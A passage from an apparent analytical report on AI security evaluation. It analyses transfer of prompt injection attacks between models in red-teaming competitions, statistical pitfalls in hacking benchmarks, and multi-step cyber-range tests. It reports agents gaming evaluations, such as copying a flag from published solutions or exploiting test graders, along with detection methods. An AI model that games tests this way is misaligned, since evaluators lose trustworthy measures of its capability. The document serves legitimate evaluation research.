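The lowest success rate on another model for attacks that beat Opus, 44%, comes from at most 44 attacks. If the attacks were drawn independently from all those that could beat Opus, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 30% to 59%. Both this rate and the highest, 81%, probably come from fewer than 44 attacks, because no whole number of successes out of 44 rounds to either percentage. The likely reason is that models without image support skipped the computer-use attacks.

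The interval should be wider still, because the attacks are not independent. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, including successful attacks, and people reuse their own ideas. In the most extreme case Dziemian and colleagues found, one person contributed 63 nearly identical successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models.

A standard correction divides the number of attacks by

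1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of attacks per person and r measures how similar the outcomes of one person's attacks are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose 11 people wrote four of the 44 attacks each, and r is 0.5. The divisor is then 2.5, so the 44 attacks carry as much information as about 18 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 24% and 66%. Most of the gap between the 44% and 81% cells could then be chance, especially since they are the lowest and highest of more than a dozen.

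The contrast between strong and weak sources is much more secure. The 0% success rate for Qwen3 VL attacks on Opus comes from 276 attacks. Assuming the attacks are independent, the true rate is unlikely to exceed about 2%, even if one success was rounded down to 0%. Similarity between attacks would raise that limit, but hardly enough to reach 44%.

### Shared weaknesses or strong attacks

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that overcome strong safety training "exploit more fundamental vulnerabilities" in how models follow instructions, while attacks on weaker models often rely on simpler methods that don't work on stronger ones. A simpler explanation is that only strong attacks succeed against hard targets, and strong attacks also work on easier ones. The paper on the earlier challenge is closer to this second explanation, since it proposes measuring an attack's strength by how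 well it transfers.

Much of the asymmetry follows from arithmetic. Suppose people write 10,000 attacks and try every one on both Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. At the competition's rates, 50 beat Opus and 850 beat Gemini. Suppose also that 30 beat both. Then

from Opus to Gemini: 30 / 50 = 60%

from Gemini to Opus: 30 / 850 = 3.5%

The first rate will be 17 times the second whatever number replaces the 30, because 850 is 17 times 50. So when attacks transfer better from robust models to weak ones than in the other direction, an evaluator can conclude only that the models differ in robustness. In the real competition, participants wrote different attacks for different models, so the ratio doesn't hold exactly, but the same effect is present.

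The size of the overlap is more informative. If success on one model were unrelated to success on the other, about four of the 50 attacks that beat Opus (8.5%) would also have beaten Gemini, but 30 did. The rates of 44% to 81% are far above chance, so the models are vulnerable to many of the same texts. Both explanations allow for this, since an attack can only be strong in general if many models share some weakness to it. The explanations differ on whether attacks on robust models are different in kind or only in degree, and the matrix is not enough to tell which is right.

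Differences between scenarios could produce the same gradient. Participants beat Opus in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results, while they beat Gemini in all 37. The 13 were probably among the easiest to attack on any model. Suppose attacks on some other model succeed 70% of the time in easy scenarios and 20% in hard ones, whichever model they first beat. If all the attacks that beat Opus come from easy scenarios, they will succeed 70% of the time. If the attacks that beat Qwen are split equally between easy and hard scenarios, they will succeed 45% of the time, even though they are no worse than the others.

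In the benchmark that The Decoder describes, some targets evidently resisted nearly every attack, while others were easy to beat. If every try had the same 4.7% chance of beating Opus, at least one of 100 tries would succeed 99% of the time, but the actual figure was 63%.

The organisers ran every attack on every model that could process it, so they already have the data to test the two explanations. They could take attacks from a weaker source that beat a robust model and compare them with attacks from Opus that beat the same model in the same scenario. If both groups do equally well on the remaining models, an attack's strength matters and its source does not. If the attacks from Opus still do better, they differ in some way other than strength. An evaluator could also look for pairs of models that fall to the same attacks more often than their robustness and the scenarios would predict.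 The family resemblances in the earlier challenge suggest that such pairs exist, but models from the same developer also tend to be about equally robust, which would produce some of the resemblance.

### When participants copy their own successes

Participants could switch between models at any time, and Dziemian and colleagues warn that some may have adapted successful attacks from one model to others, and that this may inflate the transfer rates. The model names were hidden, but participants could still paste the same text into each model without knowing which one it was.

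As a result, the "source" in this matrix is a model on which the attack succeeded, which may not be the model on which it was developed. The organisers removed identical texts only within the same model and scenario, so one text can appear in the benchmark under several models. When they replay the copy listed under one model on another model where the same text already succeeded, they measure whether the attack works again on that model rather than whether it transfers.

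In an invented example, 44 attacks beat Opus, but participants had developed 20 of them on model B before trying them on Opus. When all 44 are replayed on B, 16 of those 20 succeed again, as do 6 of the 24 developed on Opus. The cell for Opus attacks replayed on B therefore shows a 50% success rate (22 of 44), although only 25% of the attacks developed on Opus transferred.

The same problem may have affected OpenAI's o3 in the earlier challenge. It joined late, when participants already had attacks on other models to draw on, and according to the paper this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it. Attacks on o3 also transferred particularly well, but some may have worked on other models because they were first developed there. To separate these from attacks first developed on o3, organisers would have to record when each participant first used a text and on which model, and count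 only replays on models that the participant had not tried before.

### How CAISI and the organisers interpret the results

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, helped with the method of analysis and published its own summary, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The summary concludes that attacks on robust models were particularly likely to transfer to weaker ones, but not the other way round. It is more cautious about the cause, saying that attacks that worked across many scenarios and models did so "potentially" by exploiting shared weaknesses.

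Attacks on a less robust model can sometimes work on a more robust one. "Not the other way round" is therefore too strong as a general rule, though it is accurate for Qwen3 VL and Opus. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was easier to attack than Opus in the competition, but attacks on Sonnet worked on Opus at least 12% of the time. The developer of a robust model therefore can't ignore successful attacks on slightly less robust models, particularly those from the same family.

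Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, goes further and writes that an attacker who cracks the most robust model can probably crack everything. The matrix gives the average success on each model separately, so it does not show that a single text that beats the most robust model would probably beat all the others. The attacks that work on one model may fail on another. The share that would beat every model is at most 44%, the lowest rate in the row, and could be much lower. An attacker with several texts that beat Opus would have a better chance of beating each of the other models with at least one of them.

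### The later rounds

Gray Swan has continued the series with new scenarios and models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the prompt-injection competition in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. In October, Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company was offering $300,000 in prizes for attacks on AI agents.

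Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives headline results for a broader competition held from November 16 to 27, 2026. The 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Among the 24 ranked models, success rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates measure how well each model withstood attacks during the competition, but they don't measure transfer, which requires replaying attacks on other models and reporting the results as a matrix. They also can't be compared directly with the 2025 competition's rates of 0.5% to 8.5%, because the models and tasks have changed.

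Replayed attacks have become a standard test for new models. According to TechFeed, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on 1,130 highly transferable attacks in 28 scenarios, from a benchmark developed with Gray Swan, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. Attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time with one try and 2.0% of the time with 15 tries. The benchmark replaced the one from the 2025 Agent Red Teaming challenge, on which Claude models had almost stopped failing.

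Choosing attacks that transfer widely makes a test harder, but the resulting success rate can't be used to estimate how often attacks transfer in general. The low rates for Opus 5 also come from attacks written before it was tested. After the 2025 prompt-injection competition, Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models to help it improve those models. A new model may therefore resist the old attacks, and close variants of them, better than it would resist attacks a participant developed against it from scratch.

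Gray Swan also uses an automated attacker, Shade, which writes new injections and has learned from techniques used in the company's competitions. This avoids relying on a fixed set of old texts, but the results can still depend on which models the attacker was trained against. Reflection AI cautions that the version used to test Beam against prompt injections was trained against Claude models, so comparisons between models need care. If Shade is better at attacking Claude than other models, those other models will look safer than they are. The test also inserted Shade's injections into recorded agent sessions, and Reflection AI warns that a different model may behave unexpectedly when it takes over such a session partway through. An attack may then fail because the session is unfamiliar to the model rather than because the model resists the injection.

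## Comparing one model's scores across hacking benchmarks

Evaluators test a model on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules, and compare the results to find out how far its hacking skill carries over. These comparisons are harder to interpret than a matrix of password guessers because benchmarks differ in what the model receives, what it has to achieve and how many attempts it gets.

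### What four benchmarks sample

Cybench and NYU CTF Bench are collections of capture-the-flag exercises. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Cybench as 40 challenges from four professional competitions held between 2022 and 2024. NYU CTF Bench has 200 challenges from the university-level CSAW competitions of 2017 to 2023. Cryptography puzzles make up 40% of Cybench and about 27% of NYU CTF Bench, while attacks on compiled programs make up 5% of Cybench and 20% of NYU CTF Bench. A model that is good at cryptography therefore has an advantage on Cybench unrelated to the level of the competitions.

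In both, a success is a correct flag, but evaluators differ in how many chances they give. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) allows three submissions per attempt on Cybench and averages three attempts per challenge. Zhuo and colleagues give each model one attempt.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 1,507 past flaws in 188 open-source projects. The flaws come from the records of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of unusual inputs. In the main version of the test, called level 1, the agent receives a short description of the flaw and the source code from before the repair, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. The input succeeds if it crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one.

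FrontierCyber, which the AI-security testing company Irregular released in June 2026, tests models on current phones, databases, browsers and other products with their normal defences in place. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look. The model has a fixed goal, such as reading a protected file, and a hidden flag appears only when the model reaches it.

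| Benchmark | Tasks | What the agent starts with | What counts as success | What the tasks mostly leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 puzzles from professional competitions | A puzzle that has a solution | The correct flag | Large programs, defenders |
| NYU CTF Bench | 200 puzzles from a university competition | A puzzle that has a solution | The correct flag | Large programs, defenders |
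| CyberGym | 1,507 past flaws in C and C++ software | Source code and a description of the flaw | An input that crashes only the unrepaired version | Finding flaws unaided, using them to break in, flaws unrelated to memory |
| FrontierCyber | Goals on current products | A goal and a starting position | A hidden flag or similar evidence | Avoiding detection, moving through large networks |

Irregular does not know the solution when it sets a FrontierCyber challenge, so a failure can mean either that the model missed a usable flaw or that none existed. Nobody knows the highest possible score. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) warns that hacking benchmarks are "not a common scale".

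### CyberGym scores since 2025

When CyberGym came out in June 2025, the best systems solved about a fifth of the tasks. Since then the leading laboratories' scores have risen above 80%:

| Date | System | CyberGym score |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.9% |
| 2025 | GPT-5 with high reasoning effort | 22.0% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 81.8% |
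| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% |
| September 2026 | Feyospace-s1 | 63.2% |

The 2025 scores come from Wang and colleagues. Anthropic published the score for Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to vetted partners because of its hacking ability. The three June scores are OpenAI's, as reported in Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*. Feyospace-s1 comes from *Feyospace-v1*, by a seven-person team, Li, W and colleagues (2026). It ranked tenth on the official leaderboard on September 1, by which time the team, with an open model, had reached almost three times the previous year's best score.

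The website Tech Jacks Solutions warns that Anthropic's result covers all 1,507 tasks, while some of the original results cover a subset of 300. This matters little here because Wang and colleagues chose the subset at random, and using it adds only about five percentage points of uncertainty in either direction to GPT-5's 22%.

Differences in effort affect scores more. The original full runs cost about $2 per task, and GPT-5 scored only 7.7% with minimal reasoning. Laboratories ran the later tests themselves, so the rise from about 20% to 83% reflects any increase in spending or improvement in the tools around the model, as well as progress in the models.

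Newer results are harder to compare because laboratories have moved to other tests. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, from November 2026, does not list CyberGym. It gives 89.6% on CVE Rediscovery and 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's benchmark of multi-stage attacks. The same table gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber 61% on CyScenarioBench, but according to a note, each laboratory's scores come from its own set of tasks. The 15-point difference may therefore be partly due to the tasks.

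### First scores on FrontierCyber

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the first model with a published FrontierCyber score. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, it solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges, or 9.6%. The assessment also included Irregular's 22 medium and hard Atomic challenges, which are short tasks with a single goal, and the model solved each of them at least once.

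The previous model, GPT-5.5, scored 81.8% on CyberGym, and Irregular judged GPT-5.6 Sol to be slightly stronger at hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore probably have scored around 80% on CyberGym too, about 70 points above its FrontierCyber result.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* later tested two models on a newer version of FrontierCyber with 226 challenges. The table also includes their scores on ExploitBench. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity* describes ExploitBench as a test of turning known flaws in browser engines into progressively stronger attacks. The ExploitBench scores come from OpenAI, and the 100% is from its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement.

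| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 73.5% | 100% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, challenges solved | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 9.6% to 15% between the two reports, although the model was the same. Irregular had warned that this could happen because it adds challenges and updates products, and because unknown flaws may become public from one month to the next. It therefore compares models only on the same version of the benchmark and at the same time. Under this rule, the result of 86 solved challenges can be compared with 34 but not with 19.

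Irregular's difficulty ratings also need careful interpretation, because they are predictions made before any model attempts the challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of the challenges rated easy, 15% of those rated medium and 17% of those rated hard. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any in the top band, Elite. The ratings separated Elite challenges from the rest but did not order the others correctly for either model. A claim that a model can handle hard targets but not Elite ones therefore rests partly on ratings that have so far been poor predictors of success below the Elite band.

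### Why a gap between benchmarks is not a transfer loss

GPT-6 Astra's score is 62 points lower on FrontierCyber than on ExploitBench. To tell how much of this raw drop is lost skill, an evaluator would need an equally capable agent that had developed its skill on targets like those in FrontierCyber, to serve as the reference attack. GPT-6 Astra solved 38% of the challenges, so its retention would be 95% if such an agent solved 40% of them, and 48% if it solved 80%. Nobody has published a result for such an agent, so the gap is consistent with either almost perfect transfer or the loss of about half the possible success.

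Even without a reference agent, evaluators can measure how much a score depends on the test's design by changing one feature at a time. Wang and colleagues did this with GPT-4.1 on CyberGym. The model succeeded on 9.4% of the tasks with a description of the flaw and 3.5% without one. The model, programs and flaws were the same, so the description accounts for the whole difference. An evaluator who treated these as two separate benchmarks might have concluded that almost two-thirds of the skill failed to transfer.

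The scoring rule can have just as large an effect. In *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) gave agents software with a known flaw but no description of it. The agents had to find a flaw, demonstrate it and repair it. GPT-5.4's success rate was 65.9% when any genuine flaw counted, and 22.2% on the same runs when the repair also had to fix the particular flaw recorded in the dataset.

Benchmarks can also test different stages of an attack. In CyberGym, the agent finishes when it has an input that triggers a flaw. In ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks, the agent starts with such an input and has to turn it into a working attack. Claude Mythos Preview produced 157 successful attacks by the intended method on ExploitGym, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko. If it attempted all the tasks, that is about 17%, compared with 83.1% on CyberGym. The gap suggests that the model found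 triggering a known flaw much easier than exploiting one. It is not evidence that the model's skill at triggering flaws was specific to CyberGym.

A comparison also has to involve the same model, which is easy to get wrong. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues, April 2026) reported that the best of ten commercially available models completed only 35% of the checkpoints in ten realistic exercises. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym the same month, but it was not on general sale, so the two studies probably describe different models. Checking the model's name is not always enough, because versions can differ. The research group Epoch AI found that two versions of Mythos Preview were in use, an early one about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5 and a much stronger one from April, and that some published tests had used the early version.

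Some evidence suggests that scores on past flaws predict the discovery of new ones. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the latest versions of 431 open-source projects, without telling them where to look. GPT-4.1, which scored 9.4% on CyberGym, found seven previously unknown flaws. GPT-5, which scored 22.0% on the subset, found 22. The researchers conclude that CyberGym is a reliable proxy for real-world ability. With only two models, though, the agreement in ranking could be chance. Both searches also covered the same kinds of software and flaw as the benchmark, so they test transfer to new flaws but not to new kinds of target.

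### How agents reach the flag

A correct flag shows that an agent found the answer, but not how. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, August 2026) examined records of about 1,400 attempts by six models on 240 challenges from four benchmarks: Cybench, InterCode-CTF, CTFTiny and a set from the training company Hack The Box. Three models came from US companies (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and three from Chinese companies (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max and GLM 5.2).

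The agents recovered 1,056 flags. The researchers classified them by whether the record showed an attack on the target before the flag appeared:

| How the agent obtained the flag | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| After carrying out an attack | 72.9% | 770 |
| By working it out, with no attack visible in the record | 10.9% | 115 |
| Without either kind of support | 16.2% | 171 |

Most of the unsupported cases, 151 in all, involved flags directly exposed in the test environment. Only 17 came from memory or outside sources. In one of these, Claude Opus 4.8 could not connect to the target, so it found the organisers' published solution and copied the flag from there. In another, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to download the program it was meant to analyse, remarked that the challenge was well known and gave the correct flag.

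The 72.9% is the closest available figure for solutions by the intended route, but it also includes any attacks that the puzzle's author had not planned, because the researchers had no official solutions to compare with. Agents may have worked out some of the 115 flags using the skill that the author wanted to test, especially in cryptography, where much of the work is calculation.

AI judges from two companies labelled every run. Human experts who reviewed a sample of 92 runs without seeing the labels agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that a solution was genuine and 86.7% of the verdicts that no attack had occurred. The main figures use the labels from Claude Opus 4.8, which was also one of the six models tested. Milner and colleagues used the other company's judge to guard against favouritism.

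The benchmark affected the share of genuine solutions more than the model did. Counting only flags that followed an attack lowered the models' scores by fairly similar proportions, between 17.4% and 22.6%. Across benchmarks, the unsupported share ranged from 8.6% on CTFTiny to 31.0% on Cybench. This distorts comparisons between the two. The median model recovered 86% of the flags on CTFTiny and 36% on Cybench, so its rate on Cybench was 42% of its rate on CTFTiny. Genuine solutions made up about 86% and 62% of those recoveries. Multiplying gives roughly

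CTFTiny: 86% × 86% = 74%

Cybench: 36% × 62% = 22%

and the Cybench rate falls to about 30% of the CTFTiny rate. Shortcuts had made the two scores look closer than the underlying performance was.

Evaluators also can't fix this by discarding a few bad challenges, because the same challenge can be a fair test of one model and a giveaway for another. Among the 196 challenges that at least one model solved, 40.3% had both supported and unsupported solutions.

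### Agents trained on one set of exercises and tested on another

Training studies come closer to measuring transfer than comparisons of finished models, because the researchers know what the source was and can test the same model before and after. For *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo and colleagues trained open models on material from hacking competitions and left out the competitions that supply the test benchmarks. They tested the models on InterCode-CTF, which uses puzzles for high-school students, and on the two harder benchmarks. These are the scores before and after training, in percent:

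| Model | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 41.8 → 64.8 | 1.6 → 6.3 | 5.0 → 10.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.4 → 73.6 | 2.6 → 9.9 | 12.5 → 20.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.9 → 82.4 | 4.7 → 13.5 | 5.0 → 17.5 |
| SWE-agent-LM 32B | 34.1 → 71.4 | 4.2 → 6.8 | 5.0 → 17.5 |

Every score improved, so something the models learned was useful on competitions they had not trained on. Which score improved most depends on the measure. Qwen3 32B gained the most points on InterCode-CTF (16.5), but its score rose by the largest factor on Cybench (3.5). The share of unsolved puzzles fell by about half on InterCode-CTF and by less than a tenth on NYU CTF Bench.

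Cybench is also very small. Qwen3 32B went from solving two puzzles to seven. If training made no difference, five changed results would all go in the same direction about one time in 16. The improvement of every model on all three benchmarks is much stronger evidence than any one model's result on one benchmark.

Other researchers had specialised the model in the table's last row to repair ordinary software. Before the hacking training, it solved 34.1% of InterCode-CTF puzzles, while Qwen2.5-Instruct, a general model of the same size and a related family, solved 68.1%. After the training, both scored 71.4%. Wang and colleagues also found that three models specialised in software repair solved at most 2% of CyberGym tasks, despite strong results on a software-repair benchmark. Skill at fixing programs evidently didn't carry over well to attacking them, at least in the open models of 2025.

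Part of the gain may come from learning how to take such a test. A smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of the software-repair model solved no tasks on any of the three benchmarks before training and 46.2% of InterCode-CTF afterwards. It may have failed every high-school puzzle at first because it couldn't use the test's tools properly, in which case training could have raised its score sharply without teaching it much about security.

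The same team reported similar gains from a different set of exercises in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They removed three training challenges that also appeared in the tests, and report improvements of up to 9.9 points over the untrained models on the same three benchmarks. Their best model solved 31.9% of all the test puzzles, compared with 33.4% for the best *Cyber-Zero* model. InterCode-CTF supplies 91 of the 323 puzzles and most of the successes, so the overall score is weak evidence of performance on harder targets.

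Later, *CyberForge* (2026) trained models on flaws in C and C++ programs, then tested them on SEC-bench, which uses the same languages, and on PatchEval, which has 230 flaws in Python, JavaScript and Go. A version of the 12-billion-parameter model improved from 8.7% to 16.7% on SEC-bench and from 3.9% to 12.8% on PatchEval. In percentage points, the gain was slightly larger on the languages it had not trained on.

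*CyberForge* also reports two trained versions of a smaller model, which rank in opposite orders on SEC-bench and PatchEval. One scored 10.7% on SEC-bench and 5.2% on PatchEval, while the other scored 9.3% and 9.1%. A developer who chose the version with the higher score on SEC-bench, which covers the familiar languages, would have picked the one that did much worse on the new languages in PatchEval. The SEC-bench difference is only 1.4 points and may be chance, which is another reason not to rely on it.

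By September 2026, the same approach was producing much higher scores. An open model from *CyberFactory* (2026) solved 58.1% of CyberGym tasks, given an hour per task. Li and colleagues report that their three models improved by an average of 23.76% on CyberGym and 10.49% on a pool of capture-the-flag benchmarks. They trained the models on both kinds of task, so we can't tell from the smaller capture-the-flag gain how well skill transferred from one kind to the other.

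None of these studies yields a retention figure, because none includes a comparable agent trained on the target exercises as a reference.

### Contamination and scoring shortcuts

Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues argue in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) that hacking benchmarks are unusually easy to cheat because cheating requires the same skill they test. An agent that is good at finding weaknesses may find one in the test environment more easily than in the target. They cite an audit in which agents could get full marks on well-known software benchmarks by exploiting the tests themselves.

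They illustrate the problem with an imaginary benchmark. An agent writes a program to probe the target for flaws, but the program has a bug and crashes. The grader checks only whether something crashed, so the agent gets credit for a flaw in its own program. CyberGym's rule prevents this particular error because the evaluators run the agent's input themselves on both the old and the repaired versions of the target.

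Contamination is harder to exclude, because past flaws and competition puzzles have public write-ups. Milner and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues' *CTFusion* (2026), in which agents solved 14.4% of NYU CTF Bench but 6.3% of the challenges in live competitions. The live challenges may have been harder, so that gap alone doesn't prove contamination. More direct evidence comes from a second result, in which web search raised an agent's score from 12.59% to 24.07% and several of the flags it submitted came from published solutions.

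Wang and colleagues looked for contamination in CyberGym by comparing flaws made public before and after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. If models were remembering answers, they should do better on the older flaws:

| Model | Flaws from before the cutoff | Flaws from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% | 5.6% |
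| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| o4-mini | 2.4% | 2.8% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that contamination has little effect. Three of the four results support that conclusion. However, GPT-4.1 was tested on only 142 newer flaws and reproduced eight, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 11%, which includes both no contamination and a loss of more than two-thirds. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern in *CyberGym-E2E*. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well on old and new flaws, while GPT-5.2 scored 21.7% on the old ones and 13.0% on the new ones, a difference that was also not statistically significant.

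These checks cover models that scored far lower than today's. The newest flaw in CyberGym dates from April 21, 2025, so the benchmark has no flaws from after the training cutoff of more recent models such as Claude Opus 4.5, whose cutoff is in May 2025. This method therefore can't show how much of an 83% or 90% score on CyberGym comes from memory.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also hypothesize that a model may improve by learning the general format of capture-the-flag exercises, even if it has never seen the puzzles in the test. This is consistent with a result in *Cyber-Zero*, where one model went from solving none of the high-school puzzles to solving almost half. Zhuo and colleagues removed overlapping tasks from the training data, but that would not prevent a model from learning the format.

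They recommend detecting cheating by hiding random strings in places an honest solver has no reason to visit. If an agent repeats one of these strings, it has looked where it shouldn't have, and evaluators should not trust its score. They also recommend keeping the answers on a separate, protected system and monitoring what the agent does during the test.

### How benchmarks age

A benchmark distinguishes less well between models as their scores approach the maximum. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are 1.3 points apart on CyberGym, but Epoch AI found that the April version of Mythos Preview was much better at developing working attacks. Several benchmarks that people first used to compare the two models were almost saturated, which hid the difference.

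The highest achievable score may also be below 100%. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, reports that some of the remaining failures come from faulty descriptions, limits in the testing software or agents finding a different bug. Several companies now claim scores above 90%, and depthfirst argues that the difference between 90% and 95% may mostly reflect how well a company has adapted to the benchmark. The company sells security products and has its own benchmark, but the original data support its concern. Wang and colleagues checked 300 tasks by hand and found that 96% had adequate descriptions, so about one in 25 may be unfair. Zhuo and colleagues found faults in 6% of the capture-the-flag challenges they used.

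Companies can quickly reach top scores on hacking benchmarks when they aim for them. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026) that the company's agents had passed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and help from human experts. He called the benchmarks "useless". That is too harsh for smaller models, whose scores still differ widely, but Armadin's fast success is a good reason not to treat a top score as evidence of how a model would perform on other targets.

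Abdelnabi and colleagues propose treating a benchmark like a consumer price index, with a basket of tasks that changes as software does. FrontierCyber comes close to this, and its changing scores for GPT-5.6 Sol show that results from different months are no longer comparable when the tasks change. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore suggest keeping one stable set of tasks to track progress and adding a second set that evaluators replace regularly.

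### Small budgets and weak tools

Evaluators can also underestimate a model. Shi and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 with different spending limits per task. These are its success rates at finding, demonstrating and repairing a flaw:

| Limit per task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.4% | 4.7% |
| $2 | 2.0% | 11.9% |
| $5 | 11.0% | 17.4% |
| $10 | 19.2% | 22.6% |
| No spending limit | 34.1% | not tested |

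Opus 4.5 cost more per word than the other models, and more than half of its runs hit the $10 limit before finishing. With a $1 limit, it appears almost incapable of the task. When the researchers removed the limit and let the agent retry the tasks it had failed, with feedback, its score rose to 41.2%.

A spending limit can also put expensive models at a disadvantage. Zhuo and colleagues replaced a limit of $3 per task with a limit of 40 exchanges between the model and its tools, so that price no longer affected the result. Milner and colleagues kept a $3 limit, and some of their failed runs may have needed more money.

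The software around a model also affects its score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 10.6% of the tasks in *CyberGym-E2E* with one set of tools and 5.4% with another. In the original CyberGym tests, o4-mini often stopped to ask the user for permission, and these runs counted as failures because nobody was there to answer. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) reviews published benchmarks and concludes that adding agent tools to a model improves its results more than moving to the next model generation.

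A model can also solve different tasks with different agent software. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 with four sets of agent software, which scored similarly. Together they solved 18.4% of the tasks, almost twice as many as the best one alone, though some of that increase comes from having four attempts instead of one. An attacker can try several sets, so any single score is a low estimate of what the model can help someone achieve. Irregular therefore reports the result from the best set, although the best of several results is also partly due to luck.

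Scoring rules can also hide successes. In the original CyberGym runs, agents produced 759 inputs that crashed even the repaired version of a program, and all of them counted as failures. When Wang and colleagues tried these inputs on the newest versions, 35 still caused crashes, which led them to nine previously unreported flaws. Finding an unknown flaw is arguably more impressive than reproducing a known one, but only reproducing the known one counted as a success.

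Unequal spending or time limits can create an apparent transfer loss. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 62.6% of the tasks in *CyberGym-E2E* without a spending limit and on 37.9% with a limit of $10 and 90 minutes. An evaluator who used identical tasks for the source and target benchmarks, but limited only the target runs, could therefore see a loss of about 25 percentage points.

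## Tests on simulated and real networks

An attacker usually has to complete many steps in a row to take over a company's network, and failing at one can end the attack. Hacking exercises test these steps separately, so a model's average score on them poorly predicts how often it would complete the whole sequence.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, started with public capture-the-flag exercises and then built its own cyber ranges. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the exercises were too simple and unrealistic, and that they poorly represented defenders' monitoring.

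### From single exercises to a 32-step attack

One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives an average of 22 steps over all ten attempts, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

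Small differences in reliability matter a great deal over 32 steps. If a model has the same chance p of completing each step, and the steps are independent, then

chance of completing the range = p³²

A model that completes 90% of steps would finish the range 3% of the time. At 96% it would finish 27% of the time, and at 98% about half the time. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can retry them, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows how a modest improvement in skill can greatly increase the number of complete attacks. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded six times, compared with three for the earlier version.

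AISI's own exercises did roughly predict which models would finish the range. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives these scores on expert-level exercises:

| Model | Expert-level exercises | Complete attacks on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April version) | 68.6% | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 0 of 10 |

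The two models that scored around 70% on the exercises both finished the range, and GPT-5.4 did not. Neither test separates the top two, which differ by one successful attempt on the range. The article on the later version of Mythos reports three successes for GPT-5.5, which would make them equal there.

A failed attempt on a range shows only the first obstacle that the model could not pass. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system. AISI cautions that this does not show that the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary office computers. The later version of the model completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

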